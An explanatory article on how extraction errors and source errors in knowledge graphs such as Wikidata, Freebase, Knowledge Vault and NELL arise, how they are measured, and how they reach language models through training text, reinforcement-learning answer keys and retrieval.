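# How errors in automatically extracted structured data reach language models' beliefs and retrieved answers

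## What structured knowledge is and how it reaches a language model

A knowledge graph is a large collection of facts in a form that software can search and combine. Each fact is a triple, a record with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Tom Cruise, birth date, 3 July 1962). Google has shown boxes of such facts beside its search results since 2012 (Dong, 2023, *Generations of Knowledge Graphs*), and voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri draw on similar data. Language models now learn from knowledge graphs and consult them. People can't enter billions of triples by hand, so most large graphs depend on extractors, programs that turn text, tables or page markup into triples and sometimes produce false ones.

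*Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) lists the triple (Mozart, notable work, Salzburg) among the mistakes of a language model that had to label the relation between pairs of names in a text. The correct label was "place of birth". If this triple entered a knowledge graph, a program that turns triples into ordinary sentences (verbalization) would write that Salzburg is a notable work by Mozart. A model that saw the sentence often enough in training could come to repeat it. Another model could give the same wrong answer without any training on it if it looked Mozart up in the graph when asked. Everything after the extraction is hypothetical for this triple, but developers do turn graphs into training text, and models do answer wrongly from triples they have looked up.

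### Triples, identifiers and schemas

Formally, a knowledge graph is a directed, labelled multigraph. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (Jarnac, Chabot and Couceiro, 2024) writes it as (E, R, T), where E is the set of entities, R the set of relations and T the set of triples. In a drawing of the graph, each entity is a point and each triple is an arrow from subject to object, labelled with the predicate, which names the relation. "Multigraph" means that several arrows may join the same two points, as when a person was born and buried in the same city. An object can also be a plain value, such as a date or a price.

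Names are ambiguous, so most general-purpose graphs give every entity an identifier. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) prints a raw record from Wikidata, the graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia: "Q41309 — P:27 — Q171150". The first code stands for Franz Liszt, the second for "country of citizenship" and the third for the Kingdom of Hungary. An extractor that finds "Jordan" in a sentence has to choose between the code for a basketball player and the code for a country, an example from *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021). This choice is called entity linking, and a wrong choice attaches a true statement to the wrong subject.

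A schema, or ontology, defines which classes of entity exist and which predicates may connect them. Schemas can be detailed. Freebase, an early public graph, had 52 entity types and 155 relationships for films alone. A schema also catches some errors. Weikum and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a record stating that Jeff Bezos won a Grammy, which breaks a rule that any person who wins one must be a musician. A similar rule, that a notable work must be a creative work, would reject the Salzburg triple. But no rule of this kind would reject the equally false (Mozart, place of birth, Vienna), because Vienna is a valid type of entity for a place of birth.

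### Four ways to build a graph

Automatic construction began with Wikipedia. Many articles carry an infobox, a panel of attributes and values at the top of the page, and a program can convert each row into a triple. DBpedia and YAGO, which appeared around 2007, were both built this way, though YAGO also used WordNet, a hand-made database of English words. Wikipedia's language editions sometimes disagree, so DBpedia has a module that scores competing values by qualities such as recency and reputation before it merges them. According to Jarnac and colleagues, YAGO's makers check randomly chosen facts by hand against the Wikipedia pages they came from.

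That check can expose the extractor's mistakes but not Wikipedia's. An extraction error is a false or unsupported triple that the extractor produced although the source did not say it, such as the Salzburg triple. A source error is a false triple that the extractor copied correctly from a source that was wrong. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, reported what ChatGPT flagged when asked to find errors in Wikipedia articles. One item was the infobox of 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, which gave a floor count of 70, while outside authorities give 67 or 66. An extractor that copied that number correctly would have produced a false triple.

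Other projects extracted facts from the open web. NELL, Carnegie Mellon University's "never-ending language learner", ran continuously from January 2010 to September 2018. Starting from a schema, some seed examples and a body of text, it learned patterns such as "X singer Y", which counted as evidence that Y belongs to the band X. "Nine Inch Nails singer Trent Reznor" thus yielded (Nine Inch Nails, band member, Trent Reznor). Google's Knowledge Vault read web text, web tables, page markup and sites with a regular layout for data. By Dong's account, it extracted 100 million triples with over 90% confidence, 94 million of them from those regular sites, and NELL extracted 435,000. At the time, Freebase held 637 million triples and Google's own Knowledge Graph 18 billion. Open-web extraction therefore added less to the big commercial graphs than its fame suggests. Dong concludes that structured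 sources remained the best for this kind of knowledge.

Wikidata, launched in 2012, relies on volunteers and on bots, which are programs that edit in bulk. Anyone may edit most of it, even without an account. The software warns editors when an entry breaks a constraint, and statements can carry references that give their provenance, meaning where a fact came from and how someone obtained it. According to Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026), in *Wikidata Search Traces*, the graph now describes more than 100 million entities. Their working copy, a snapshot from February 2026, keeps about 48 million entities and 262 million facts that link one entity to another. Wikidata is not a purely human product, since it also imports other datasets, and *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* points out that wholesale extraction by bots can change what the data mean. English Wikipedia separates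 Tibet, the region, from the Tibet Autonomous Region, the political unit. Other editions make the distinction differently, and a central database must combine them.

Language models can now extract structured data themselves. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes DualGraph, a research assistant in which a language model reads documents and writes triples from them as it works. Its first pass over 100 research tasks produced 6,014 triples, of which the researchers judged 2.4% anomalous. DualGraph deletes or corrects a link when later evidence contradicts it. Smaller models are weaker extractors, and a single error can do a lot of damage when an answer depends on a chain of links. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) describes a model that builds a family tree from a story and records a sister as a cousin. The program that reasons over the tree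 then fails on questions about distant relatives.

Wikidata is still growing, and Google's Knowledge Graph appears to be, judging by its search panels in August 2026. NELL has stopped, and Google closed Freebase in 2016, six years after buying it. The state of Knowledge Vault is hard to establish because companies publish little about their private graphs. *Public Knowledge Graphs*, a University of Mannheim lecture from October 2025, ranks DBpedia and YAGO with Wikidata as the most used public graphs. DualGraph and similar systems make a graph for the task at hand, so there is no shared public copy for volunteers to correct. Newer graphs also reuse data from older ones. Part of Freebase moved into Wikidata, and YAGO has built on Wikidata since its fourth version, so an error can remain in use after the project that first recorded it has ended.

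### How a model comes to state a fact

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model acquires most of its general knowledge. The training software shows the model text in small pieces called tokens and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch, the software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Langlais and colleagues put the training data of recent, publicly documented models such as DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. A model that has seen Liszt's citizenship in many of its documents will complete a sentence about it correctly. However, it has no index linking the answer to those documents, so a later correction to one of them does not change the weights until someone trains the model again.

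In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches documents or triples that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. This evidence can be newer than the training data, and a reader can inspect it if the system displays it. A correction at the source can take effect as soon as the search program fetches the corrected version. In graph-based retrieval, the search program finds its evidence through a knowledge graph, often one that a language model has built.

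A model belief is an answer that a model gives consistently across different wordings of a question, without looking anything up. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience. An inherited error is a false statement that a model makes because its training data or retrieved evidence contained it. A hallucination is a false statement that no source supplied.

The term "hallucination" is often used more loosely than this. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, opens its discussion of AI hallucinations with a case from February 2025 involving Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. AI Overviews presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Under the definitions above, that is an inherited error, because the falsehood was already on the page. The Miami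 Herald found another example. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, AI Overviews gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. One of the three pages it linked to, the Wikipedia article, gave both years. The distinction matters because better training against inventing facts may reduce hallucinations, but a model that accurately repeats its evidence will still repeat the errors in it.

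### The routes from a graph to a model

The most direct route is training text, and open projects have published how they produced theirs. Langlais and colleagues, working with Wikimedia Deutschland, converted the whole of Wikidata into text across some 300 languages and put it into Common Corpus, a training set of about two trillion tokens. The Liszt record became "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary". They then trained two small models on the corpus, using only a filtered part for the smaller one. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) did something similar for Dutch, using Wikidata in place of Wikipedia because Wikipedia's licence ruled it out of their collection. Scripts turned triples into plain Dutch sentences, and a language model, Phi-4, paraphrased them for variety. The corpus went into the first version of GPT-NL, a Dutch language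 model. Both teams' published example sentences carry no reference, so a reader of the training text could not trace the fact to its source.

It is unclear how far this extends to the best-known commercial models. Langlais and colleagues remark that language models had hardly used Wikidata before. But *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) calls Wikipedia a staple of large pretraining collections, so an error in an article can reach a model through the article's text, even if the developer never used a knowledge graph.

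Graphs also supply answer keys. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a grader compares the attempt with a stored answer, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the stored answer is false, the reward goes to the model that gives the false answer. Chenene and colleagues, who built a dataset for training search agents, show how a graph generates such questions. Their example asks which race took place at the Circuit de Monaco and was part of the 1986 Formula One World Championship. The answer is the intersection of two sets:

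T = {events located at Circuit de Monaco} ∩ {events that are part of the 1986 season}

Replacing the circuit's name with a description, such as a street circuit for auto racing, makes the question harder. After every replacement, code checks that T still contains exactly one entity and that dropping any new condition would let in another. Both checks run against the frozen copy of Wikidata, so they establish that the answer is unique in the graph but not that it is true. If the graph placed a race at the wrong circuit, a wrong answer could pass both checks.

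Several research groups make training questions in related ways. *DeepDive* (2025) takes random walks through a knowledge graph and has a language model obscure the names along the path, and *EG-GRPO* (2026) starts from similar chains of facts. In *KG-Hopper* (2026) the reward is a sum of four parts:

R_final = R_search + R_format + R_reason + R_answer

The first term rewards the model for each query it sends to the graph, specifically to keep it from relying on what it already knows. The last term is 1 if a judging model accepts the final answer and 0 if not. Where the answer key comes from the same graph, both terms push the model to agree with the graph.

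There is also direct evidence that a commercial developer uses this route. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes a "Web Knowledge Graph" whose less common entities serve as starting points for multi-step search questions. The company first discards any question that a model without search tools answers correctly in at least one of eight attempts. This removes easy questions, but a question with a wrong answer key would tend to survive, because a model that gave the true answer would not match the key. A verification agent later compares the candidate answers and the key with the evidence and rejects incorrect labels, which should remove some of these questions. *EG-GRPO* lists three other leading systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, among the agents with proprietary data, so outsiders cannot check how many of their training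 questions, if any, came from a graph.

In the remaining route, a system fetches structured data as evidence when it receives a question. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which has a co-author at Wikimedia Deutschland, lists search engines, digital assistants and AI models among the users of Wikidata. In experiments, models have answered incorrectly when given such evidence. *ARK-V1* (2025) reports a test of the agent ARK-V1, which answers questions by exploring a knowledge graph. The graph held triples that pointed to opposite conclusions. One path supported the correct answer, "true", but GPT-5-Mini and three Qwen3 models stopped at a triple about a short story and answered "false".

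In consumer products, the public usually sees only the source of a claim and the answer displayed, not the steps between them. On 12 August 2026, Google's panel for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave that day as his date of death. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, traced the claim to a vandalised Wikipedia page. Google said that the date was "not a manual change" and that vandalism of public sources can affect its results. According to the timeline in tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*, the false edit went live at 09:47 UTC and a volunteer reverted it at 10:29. A screenshot of the panel with the date of death appeared at 12:36, three minutes before a second account put the claim back into the article. Google's system had apparently kept the claim for about two hours after it was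 removed from Wikipedia.

The false date in that panel came from the Knowledge Graph, and no language model wrote the panel. Google says that the Gemini model behind AI Overviews works with the same graph, but the company does not show which triples, if any, enter a given answer. For the answer about the Marley museum, it displayed three web links, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a triple with the year 1987 also contributed.

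## How automatic extraction produces false facts

Google researchers have published detailed accounts of how their extractors fail. An extractor has to find the words that express a fact, link the names in them to specific entities, and match the relation to a predicate in the schema. An error at any of these steps can produce a false triple that looks like any other.

### A failure at each step

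Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014), in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, use the example "Tom Cruise is an American film actor and producer". The sentence contains three facts, one about nationality and two about professions, and the software has to separate them and apply "film" to both professions. When this step fails, the wrong words end up in the triple, as when one of Google's extractors mistook part of an album's name for the artist.

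The team found an entity-linking error that attached a triple about the Broadway show *Les Misérables* to the novel of the same name. The statement may well have been true of the show, but in the graph it was a claim about the novel.

Matching the predicate is hard because many sentences contain no word for the relation. No word in the Tom Cruise sentence means "nationality", so the extractor has to infer the predicate from "American". In Google's data, an extractor failed at this step and recorded a book's author as its editor. A schema rule would not catch that mistake, since authors and editors are both people.

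Google's text extractors recognised relations using patterns learned from sentences that seemed to express triples already in Freebase. A pattern can be right often enough to be useful and still fail in some cases. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "A, the president of B", from which an extractor might conclude that A has the nationality B. That conclusion is right when B is a country but wrong when B is a company.

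### Accuracy across a billion pages

The team's 2014 knowledge fusion study measured how often such failures happen, using an early version of the Knowledge Vault collection from October 2013. Twelve extractors had processed over a billion web pages and produced 1.6 billion distinct triples about 43 million entities. About 80% of the triples came from the layout structure of pages and 19% from running text.

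People could not check that many triples by hand, so the researchers compared them with Freebase. They labeled a triple true if it appeared in Freebase and false if Freebase had a different value for the same subject and predicate. If Freebase had no value, they left the triple unlabeled and out of the test. For example, Freebase has a birth date for Tom Cruise, so a triple with any other date would be labeled false. The researchers call this rule the local closed-world assumption, because it treats Freebase as complete for any subject and predicate where it has a value.

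The rule labelled 650 million triples, or 40% of the total, and 200 million of those were true. If the unlabelled triples were as accurate as the labelled ones, about 30% of the raw output was true.

The accuracy of individual extractors ranged from 0.09, for a program that read the layout of about 925 million pages, to 0.78, for a text extractor that read Wikipedia. The source material mattered at least as much as the program, since the same software framework that reached 0.78 on Wikipedia scored only 0.25 on newswire and 0.18 on ordinary web pages. Most extractors also gave each triple a confidence score, but some extractors' scores were more useful than others. Keeping only triples with a confidence of 0.7 or more raised the accuracy of the text extractor for ordinary web pages from 0.18 to 0.80, but raised that of the extractor for page markup only from 0.28 to 0.30.

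Knowledge fusion is meant to pick out the true triples from this output. A fusion program computes the probability that each triple is true, based on which extractors found it and on which pages. The simplest method counts votes. If ten extractor-page pairs give a value for a fact and seven of them give the same one, that value gets a probability of 0.7. Voting fails badly when there is little evidence. A value given by only one pair, with no competing value, gets a probability of 1, yet only 56% of the triples with a probability of 1 were true.

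Better methods weight each source's vote by its estimated accuracy. They start with the same accuracy for every source, such as 80%, compute which values are probably true, re-estimate each source's accuracy from the probabilities of its values, and repeat. The team's best version took its starting accuracies from the comparison with Freebase. It also scored each combination of extractor, website, predicate and pattern separately, since an extractor could be nearly perfect on one site and useless on another.

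A well-calibrated system is one in which 70% of the triples with a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise at every other level. The best version came fairly close:

| Probability the system assigned | Share that was true by the Freebase test |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Below 0.1 | 0.2 |

About 10% of the triples fell into the top group and 70% into the bottom one. A developer who kept only the top group would have had a far cleaner graph than the raw output, but would have lost many true facts. Even then, 6% of the roughly 160 million triples kept, or nearly ten million, would have been marked false.

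The researchers examined 20 triples that the system had given a probability of 1 but the Freebase test had marked false, and found eight real errors. Ten triples were correct. In five of these, the system had found an additional true value that Freebase lacked, and in the other five its value was more specific or more general than Freebase's, such as "New York City" versus "USA". Freebase was plainly wrong in one other case, and the researchers could not settle another. Twenty cases are too few to correct the estimate precisely, but the accuracy of the top group was probably higher than 0.94.

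A separate check examined the causes of 25 false triples from the raw output. Eleven (44%) involved a failure in finding the triple, eleven a failure in entity linking, and five (20%) a failure in matching the predicate. Some involved more than one. Only one (4%) was a source error. This sample is also small, and the extractors date from 2013, but the software produced 24 of the 25 errors, which strongly suggests that extraction was the main cause.

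In each of the eight real errors among the confident triples, one or two extractors had made the same mistake on a great many pages, and the fusion program had counted every page as new support. Triples with 1,000 supporting extractor-page pairs were true only 75% of the time. Among triples with equal numbers of supporting pairs, those found by at least eight extractors were on average 70% more accurate than those found by a single extractor. The program could not use this difference because it treated each extractor-page pair as one source.

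### Separating bad extraction from bad pages

Combining extraction errors with a page's own errors also makes it impossible to judge a website fairly. On an average page, the accuracy of the best extractor exceeded that of the worst by 0.32, so the same page could look reliable or unreliable depending on which extractor was used. *Knowledge-Based Trust* presents a model that separately estimates whether a page states a value and whether that value is true.

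The layer for pages gives each page *w* an accuracy A, the probability that a value it states is correct. If a fact has one true value and *n* possible false ones, then:

p(w states v) = A if v is the true value, and (1 − A)/n if v is a particular false value

The layer for extractors gives each extractor *e* two numbers. R is its recall, the probability that it extracts a value the page does state. Q is the probability that it extracts a value the page does not state:

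p(e extracts v from w) = R if w states v, and Q if w does not

The model's only input is the extractions, from which it has to infer what produced them. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which five extractors are run on eight pages about Barack Obama's nationality. A dash means the extractor found nothing.

| Page | What it states | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
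| 1 | USA | USA | USA | USA | USA | Kenya |
| 2 | USA | USA | USA | USA | N. America | – |
| 3 | USA | USA | – | USA | N. America | – |
| 4 | USA | USA | – | USA | Kenya | – |
| 5 | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya | Kenya |
| 6 | Kenya | Kenya | – | Kenya | USA | – |
| 7 | nothing | – | – | Kenya | – | Kenya |
| 8 | nothing | – | – | – | – | Kenya |

There are 12 extractions for the USA and 12 for Kenya, so a simple vote is tied, even though twice as many pages state the true value as the false one.

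The two-layer model begins by estimating what each page states. An extractor that reports a value casts a presence vote for the claim that the page contains it, and one that does not report it casts an absence vote:

presence vote = ln R − ln Q

absence vote = ln(1 − R) − ln(1 − Q)

For the example, the paper assumes that the quality of the extractors is already known:

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
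|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Presence vote | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absence vote | −4.6 | −0.7 | −4.5 | −0.15 | 0 |

Extractor E5 is as likely to report a value when the page lacks it as when the page has it, so its reports are no evidence of what the page contains. Extractor E2 misses half of the values on the page, so its failure to report a value is only weak evidence that the value is absent. But E2 rarely reports a value that the page lacks, so the values it does report are good evidence.

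If a page is equally likely beforehand to state a value or not, the probability that it does is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum of the votes. E1 to E4 report that page 1 states "USA" and E5 does not, so the sum is 4.6 + 3.9 + 2.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 11.7, and the probability is almost 1. Only E4 reports "USA" from page 6, so the sum is 0.4 − 4.6 − 0.7 − 4.5 + 0 = −9.4, and the probability is almost 0. Page 7 is less clear because E3, a fairly good extractor, made a mistake on it. The sum for "Kenya" is −2.65, which gives a probability of about 0.07.

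After this step, four pages state "USA" and two state "Kenya". Each page now votes for its value with a weight of:

ln(nA / (1 − A))

With an accuracy of 0.6 for every page and ten possible false values, the weight is ln 15, or about 2.7. The USA gets 4 × 2.7 = 10.8 and Kenya gets 2 × 2.7 = 5.4. The nine values that no page states get 0. To turn these totals into probabilities, the model raises e to each total and divides by the sum over all values:

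p(USA) = e^10.8 / (e^10.8 + e^5.4 + 9) ≈ 0.995

Kenya's probability is about 0.004. The tie has disappeared because the model no longer counts the failures of E4 and E5 as evidence about Obama.

In real data nobody supplies the values of A, R and Q. The program starts from defaults (0.8 for A and R, 0.2 for Q) or from a comparison with Freebase, and alternates between estimating the facts and estimating the sources. It sets a page's accuracy to the average probability that its values are true, and gives each value a weight equal to the probability that the page really states it:

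A = Σ p(w states v) × p(v is true) / Σ p(w states v)

A value that an extractor probably made up therefore hardly affects the page's score.

The researchers ran the model on 2.8 billion triples from a later Knowledge Vault collection. The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.105, against 0.131 for the older method, and 0.054 against 0.063 when both started from Freebase. They also gave it triples that had to be wrong, such as an athlete who weighs over 1,000 pounds. It put the probability of a correct extraction below 0.1 for 80% of these, but also for 26% of the triples in Freebase. Some of the Freebase triples may have been true facts that the page did not state, so the 26% is only a rough measure of the model's mistakes.

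The scores for websites looked sensible. Of 100 sites with an estimated accuracy above 0.9, 85 passed a manual check of correctness, relevance and substance. All 15 gossip sites on a published list scored in the bottom half, although 14 of them were in the top 15% for PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is. Question-and-answer forums also scored low. One Yahoo page said that Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, was from New Zealand, an error in the source that better extraction could not remove.

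The model wrongly assumes that pages err independently. Suppose that, in the Obama example, five pages state "Kenya" and four state "USA", each with an accuracy of 0.6. The same formula then gives Kenya a probability of about 0.94. Websites copy from one another, so a false claim can easily appear on more pages than a true one. The researchers knew this and wrote that detecting copies among billions of pages needed more work.

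### Drift in a system that learns from its own output

The fusion studies measured extractors at a single moment. NELL, the Carnegie Mellon system that learned continuously from the web, had another source of error because it used what it extracted in each round as training examples for the next.

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first 67 days of a run of NELL. NELL started with 123 categories, such as city or bird, and 55 relations, each with 10 to 15 examples. Four components proposed new facts. One learned text patterns, another searched lists and tables, a third used features of the words themselves, and the last inferred facts by rules. NELL accepted a proposal if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several components agreed. It then retrained the components on the enlarged collection,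 and it never withdrew an accepted fact.

By the end it had accepted 242,453 facts. Human judges checked 100 from each third of the run:

| Rounds of learning | Facts accepted | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Precision, the share of newly accepted facts that were correct, fell from 90% to 57%. Across the whole collection, 74% of facts were correct. An estimate from a sample of 100 can be off by up to ten points, but the fall was much larger than that. *Learning to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base using Markov Logic*, by Jiang, Lowd and Dou, reports a slower decline, with precision at 90% after the first month and 71% two months later. In the original paper, all three estimates fall within the 67 days.

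NELL mistakenly accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good. It had already correctly accepted "cookies" as one, but on the web the word often appears in sentences about browser settings, so the pattern component learned that "X are enabled in" indicates a baked good. That pattern then produced "persistent cookies". The component that uses word features gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies", and because the two components agreed, NELL accepted the phrase. Requiring agreement protects against errors only when the components fail for different reasons, and here both had learned from the same word.

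The decline was uneven. Facts about which athletes play for which teams stayed at 100% in all three samples. Card games fell from 40% to 20% to 0%, while the number of accepted card games rose to 2,472 in the last third. Web spam about casinos apparently caused this drop, with NELL accepting strings such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Carlson and colleagues also attribute the overall decline partly to the easiest facts being extracted first. They do not estimate how much of the decline is due to this and how much to errors that led to further errors.

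NELL also rejected any proposed fact that conflicted with one it had already accepted. Jiang and colleagues point out that an early mistake could therefore keep out a correct fact, even one with overwhelming evidence behind it.

### What language models changed

A language model can extract triples without a store of learned patterns. A developer gives it a passage, and perhaps a list of permitted predicates and a few examples, and asks for triples. Most such systems do not retrain the model on the triples it extracts, so they avoid the mechanism behind NELL's drift.

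*A Tale of Two Graphs* reports the most favourable figures, with anomalies in 2.4% of 6,014 triples. The largest group, 1.48% of all triples, contained claims related to the evidence but not directly stated in it. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted its meaning. One triple in this last group reversed cause and effect by listing the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern media as worsening the legal barriers that transgender people face. The system, DualGraph, has a mild version of NELL's loop because it uses the graph to suggest what to search for next, but only seven anomalous triples led to a search before they were corrected.

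This audit is encouraging, but the developers were checking their own system. They also compared the triples with evidence that a language model had already selected from web pages and partly summarised, so a mistake in a summary could have passed as correct.

*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results. In its test, Qwen3-32B, a general language model with 32 billion parameters, built a graph from medical papers on diabetes. The graph scored 40.2% on a measure of factuality, and 55.6% after cleaning. The team's own model, which has only 80 million parameters but learns from the papers and a small expert-made graph, scored 69.8%, or 76.9% after cleaning. The team had an interest in the competing model doing badly, and their score isn't on the same scale as the 2.4% from the other audit. Even so, the gap between the two studies is too wide to put down to scoring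 alone, and specialised medical text is probably much harder than the general web pages in that audit.

The measured hallucination rate can depend more on the method of checking than on the choice of model. In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract triples from Volvo's 2024 annual report. They first counted a subject as hallucinated if its exact wording was missing from the passage, and 65.2% of the triples failed. Most of these were harmless rewordings. When a second language model judged whether the passage mentioned the subject in other words, the rate fell to 1.6%. For objects, it fell from 22.5% to 0.24%. The researchers reviewed only ten of the second model's decisions by hand and agreed with all ten.

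Even the lower figures need careful reading, because the tests check only whether the subject and object are in the passage and the predicate is on the permitted list, not whether the passage connects them in that way. The triple (Mozart, notable work, Salzburg) would pass if the passage mentioned Mozart and Salzburg. Llama 4 Maverick used predicates outside the permitted list in 7.3% of triples from the Volvo report and 10.6% from a report by the medical company Elekta, while Gemini never did. These violations disappeared when a model wrote a new list for each report, but that result is less impressive because each list had been made to fit the text.

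The models in these audits date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better. But developers building large graphs often choose small, cheap models, so the older results are still relevant.

Many of the mistakes also occur in the three steps of older extractors. *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026) lists unclear phrase boundaries and several entities packed into one among the faults of a graph built by a language model. Unresolved pronouns interfere with entity linking. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example (He, founded, the company), which may match its source sentence but is useless outside it. The 50 errors examined in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* include predicates that were reversed, with a region recorded as part of its own town, and start times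 confused with dates of birth. That system also missed some facts because it cut its input off at 512 characters, which sometimes removed the necessary words.

Other errors arise when a triple leaves out part of the sentence. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which an extractor may turn into a triple meaning that he did. Extractors can also drop conditions. Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, work with engineering and maintenance documents, where a relation may hold only in a certain operating mode or period. Without that condition, the triple reads as always true, and two such triples can contradict each other even though both source sentences were true. To address this, they store the condition and the source passage with the triple.

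Reading documents in small pieces also causes problems, because a model that sees one passage at a time cannot detect when a triple it extracts conflicts with another from the same document or is unrelated to the collection's subject. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) tested this by deleting the 40% of triples whose types were rarest in a graph. The accuracy of answers drawn from the graph rose slightly, from 64.85% to 65.28%, so much of what the extractor had added was evidently of no use.

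### Faithful triples that are false

Nearly all of these audits measure faithfulness, which is agreement with the text. Truth is agreement with the world, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it separately, under the name of factuality. The Obama example contains all four combinations:

| | The value is true | The value is false |
|---|---|---|
| The page states it | "USA" from page 1 | "Kenya" from page 5 |
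| The page does not state it | "USA" from page 6 | "Kenya" from page 8 |

Both entries in the bottom row are extraction errors, including the true one. "Kenya" from page 5 is a source error, and an extractor that reports it has worked correctly. Human review usually misses source errors too. *TripleGrader* (2026) describes annotators reading the source sentence and judging whether it states the relationship. An annotator who follows this procedure should approve a false triple that matches its sentence.

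A true triple that its source does not support has a false provenance, because anyone who follows the reference will not find the fact there. The next triple produced in the same way may also be wrong. Language models are more likely than older extractors to produce unsupported but true triples because they can draw on memorised facts. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on questions that a document did not contain enough evidence to answer. The models seemed somewhat more likely to answer when the document concerned real facts, which they could have memorised, than when it concerned invented ones. This is weak evidence, since the difference was not statistically significant and the task was answering questions rather than extracting triples. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, many of the loosely supported triples later turned out to be correct.

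The available evidence suggests that a model's own knowledge does not stop it from passing on falsehoods, although this evidence comes from the reverse task of turning triples into sentences. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared true triples with versions altered to be false. On a scale from 1 to 5, the faithfulness of the models' sentences was only 0.049 lower for the false versions. If extraction works similarly, a capable model will copy an error in its source about as accurately as it copies correct information.

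Measuring truth directly is harder, because the checker has to find independent evidence. *Beyond Questions* (2026) automatically checked 45,312 reference triples and confirmed 91% of those from Wikipedia but only 56% of those from other web pages. The check was good at rejecting falsehoods, accepting just 2.2% of triples that the researchers had altered by swapping in objects from other entities. They attribute the low figure for web pages mostly to searches that missed the evidence and to triples that were noisy or off-topic. The unconfirmed 44% therefore includes an unknown number of true facts.

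Better extraction also raises the share of errors that come from the sources. In Google's 2013 sample, one in 25 errors came from the source. Suppose an extractor is unfaithful in 2.4% of its triples, as in the 2026 audit, and 5% of the statements it reads are false. It will copy nearly all of those false statements faithfully, so source errors will outnumber extraction errors by about two to one.

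## How many facts in large knowledge graphs are wrong

A finished knowledge graph mixes true facts with extraction errors and source errors, and nothing in a triple itself shows which it is. The basic measure of a graph's quality is knowledge graph accuracy, the share of its triples that are true. If M is the number of triples, and 1(t) equals 1 when triple *t* is true and 0 when it is false, the accuracy μ is:

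μ = Σ 1(t) / M

Large knowledge graphs contain too many facts to check in full, so researchers check a sample and estimate the share that is correct. Wikidata alone held about 1.15 billion statements in December 2020, according to *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021). Accuracy estimates for well-known graphs range from 74% to 99%, but they cover different kinds of facts.

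### Sampling until the margin is small enough

Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, describe the standard procedure as a loop. Auditors draw a small batch of triples at random, and annotators mark each one correct or incorrect. A program then computes the share of correct triples so far and an interval around it. The auditors keep drawing batches until the margin of error (half the width of the interval) falls to a chosen limit, and stop there because every further check costs money.

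Most audits have used the Wald interval. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen triples is correct, the 95% Wald interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

To find how many triples an audit needs for a margin of 5 points, set the part after the ± sign to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

For a graph that is 85% accurate, this gives 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196 triples. The annotators would find about 167 of them correct, and the auditors would report an accuracy between 80% and 90%.

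The formula does not include the size of the graph, so a random sample of 196 triples works about as well for a billion triples as for a million. Marchesin and Silvello found the same in tests on an artificial graph of 101 million triples. Narrowing the margin of error from 5 points to 1 requires 25 times as many triples, or about 4,900.

### Checking several facts about one entity

Before annotators can check a triple about Michael Jordan, they have to work out which Michael Jordan it describes. Marchesin and Silvello use a time estimate of 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to check a fact about it. At that rate, annotating 196 triples, each about a different entity, takes 3.8 hours.

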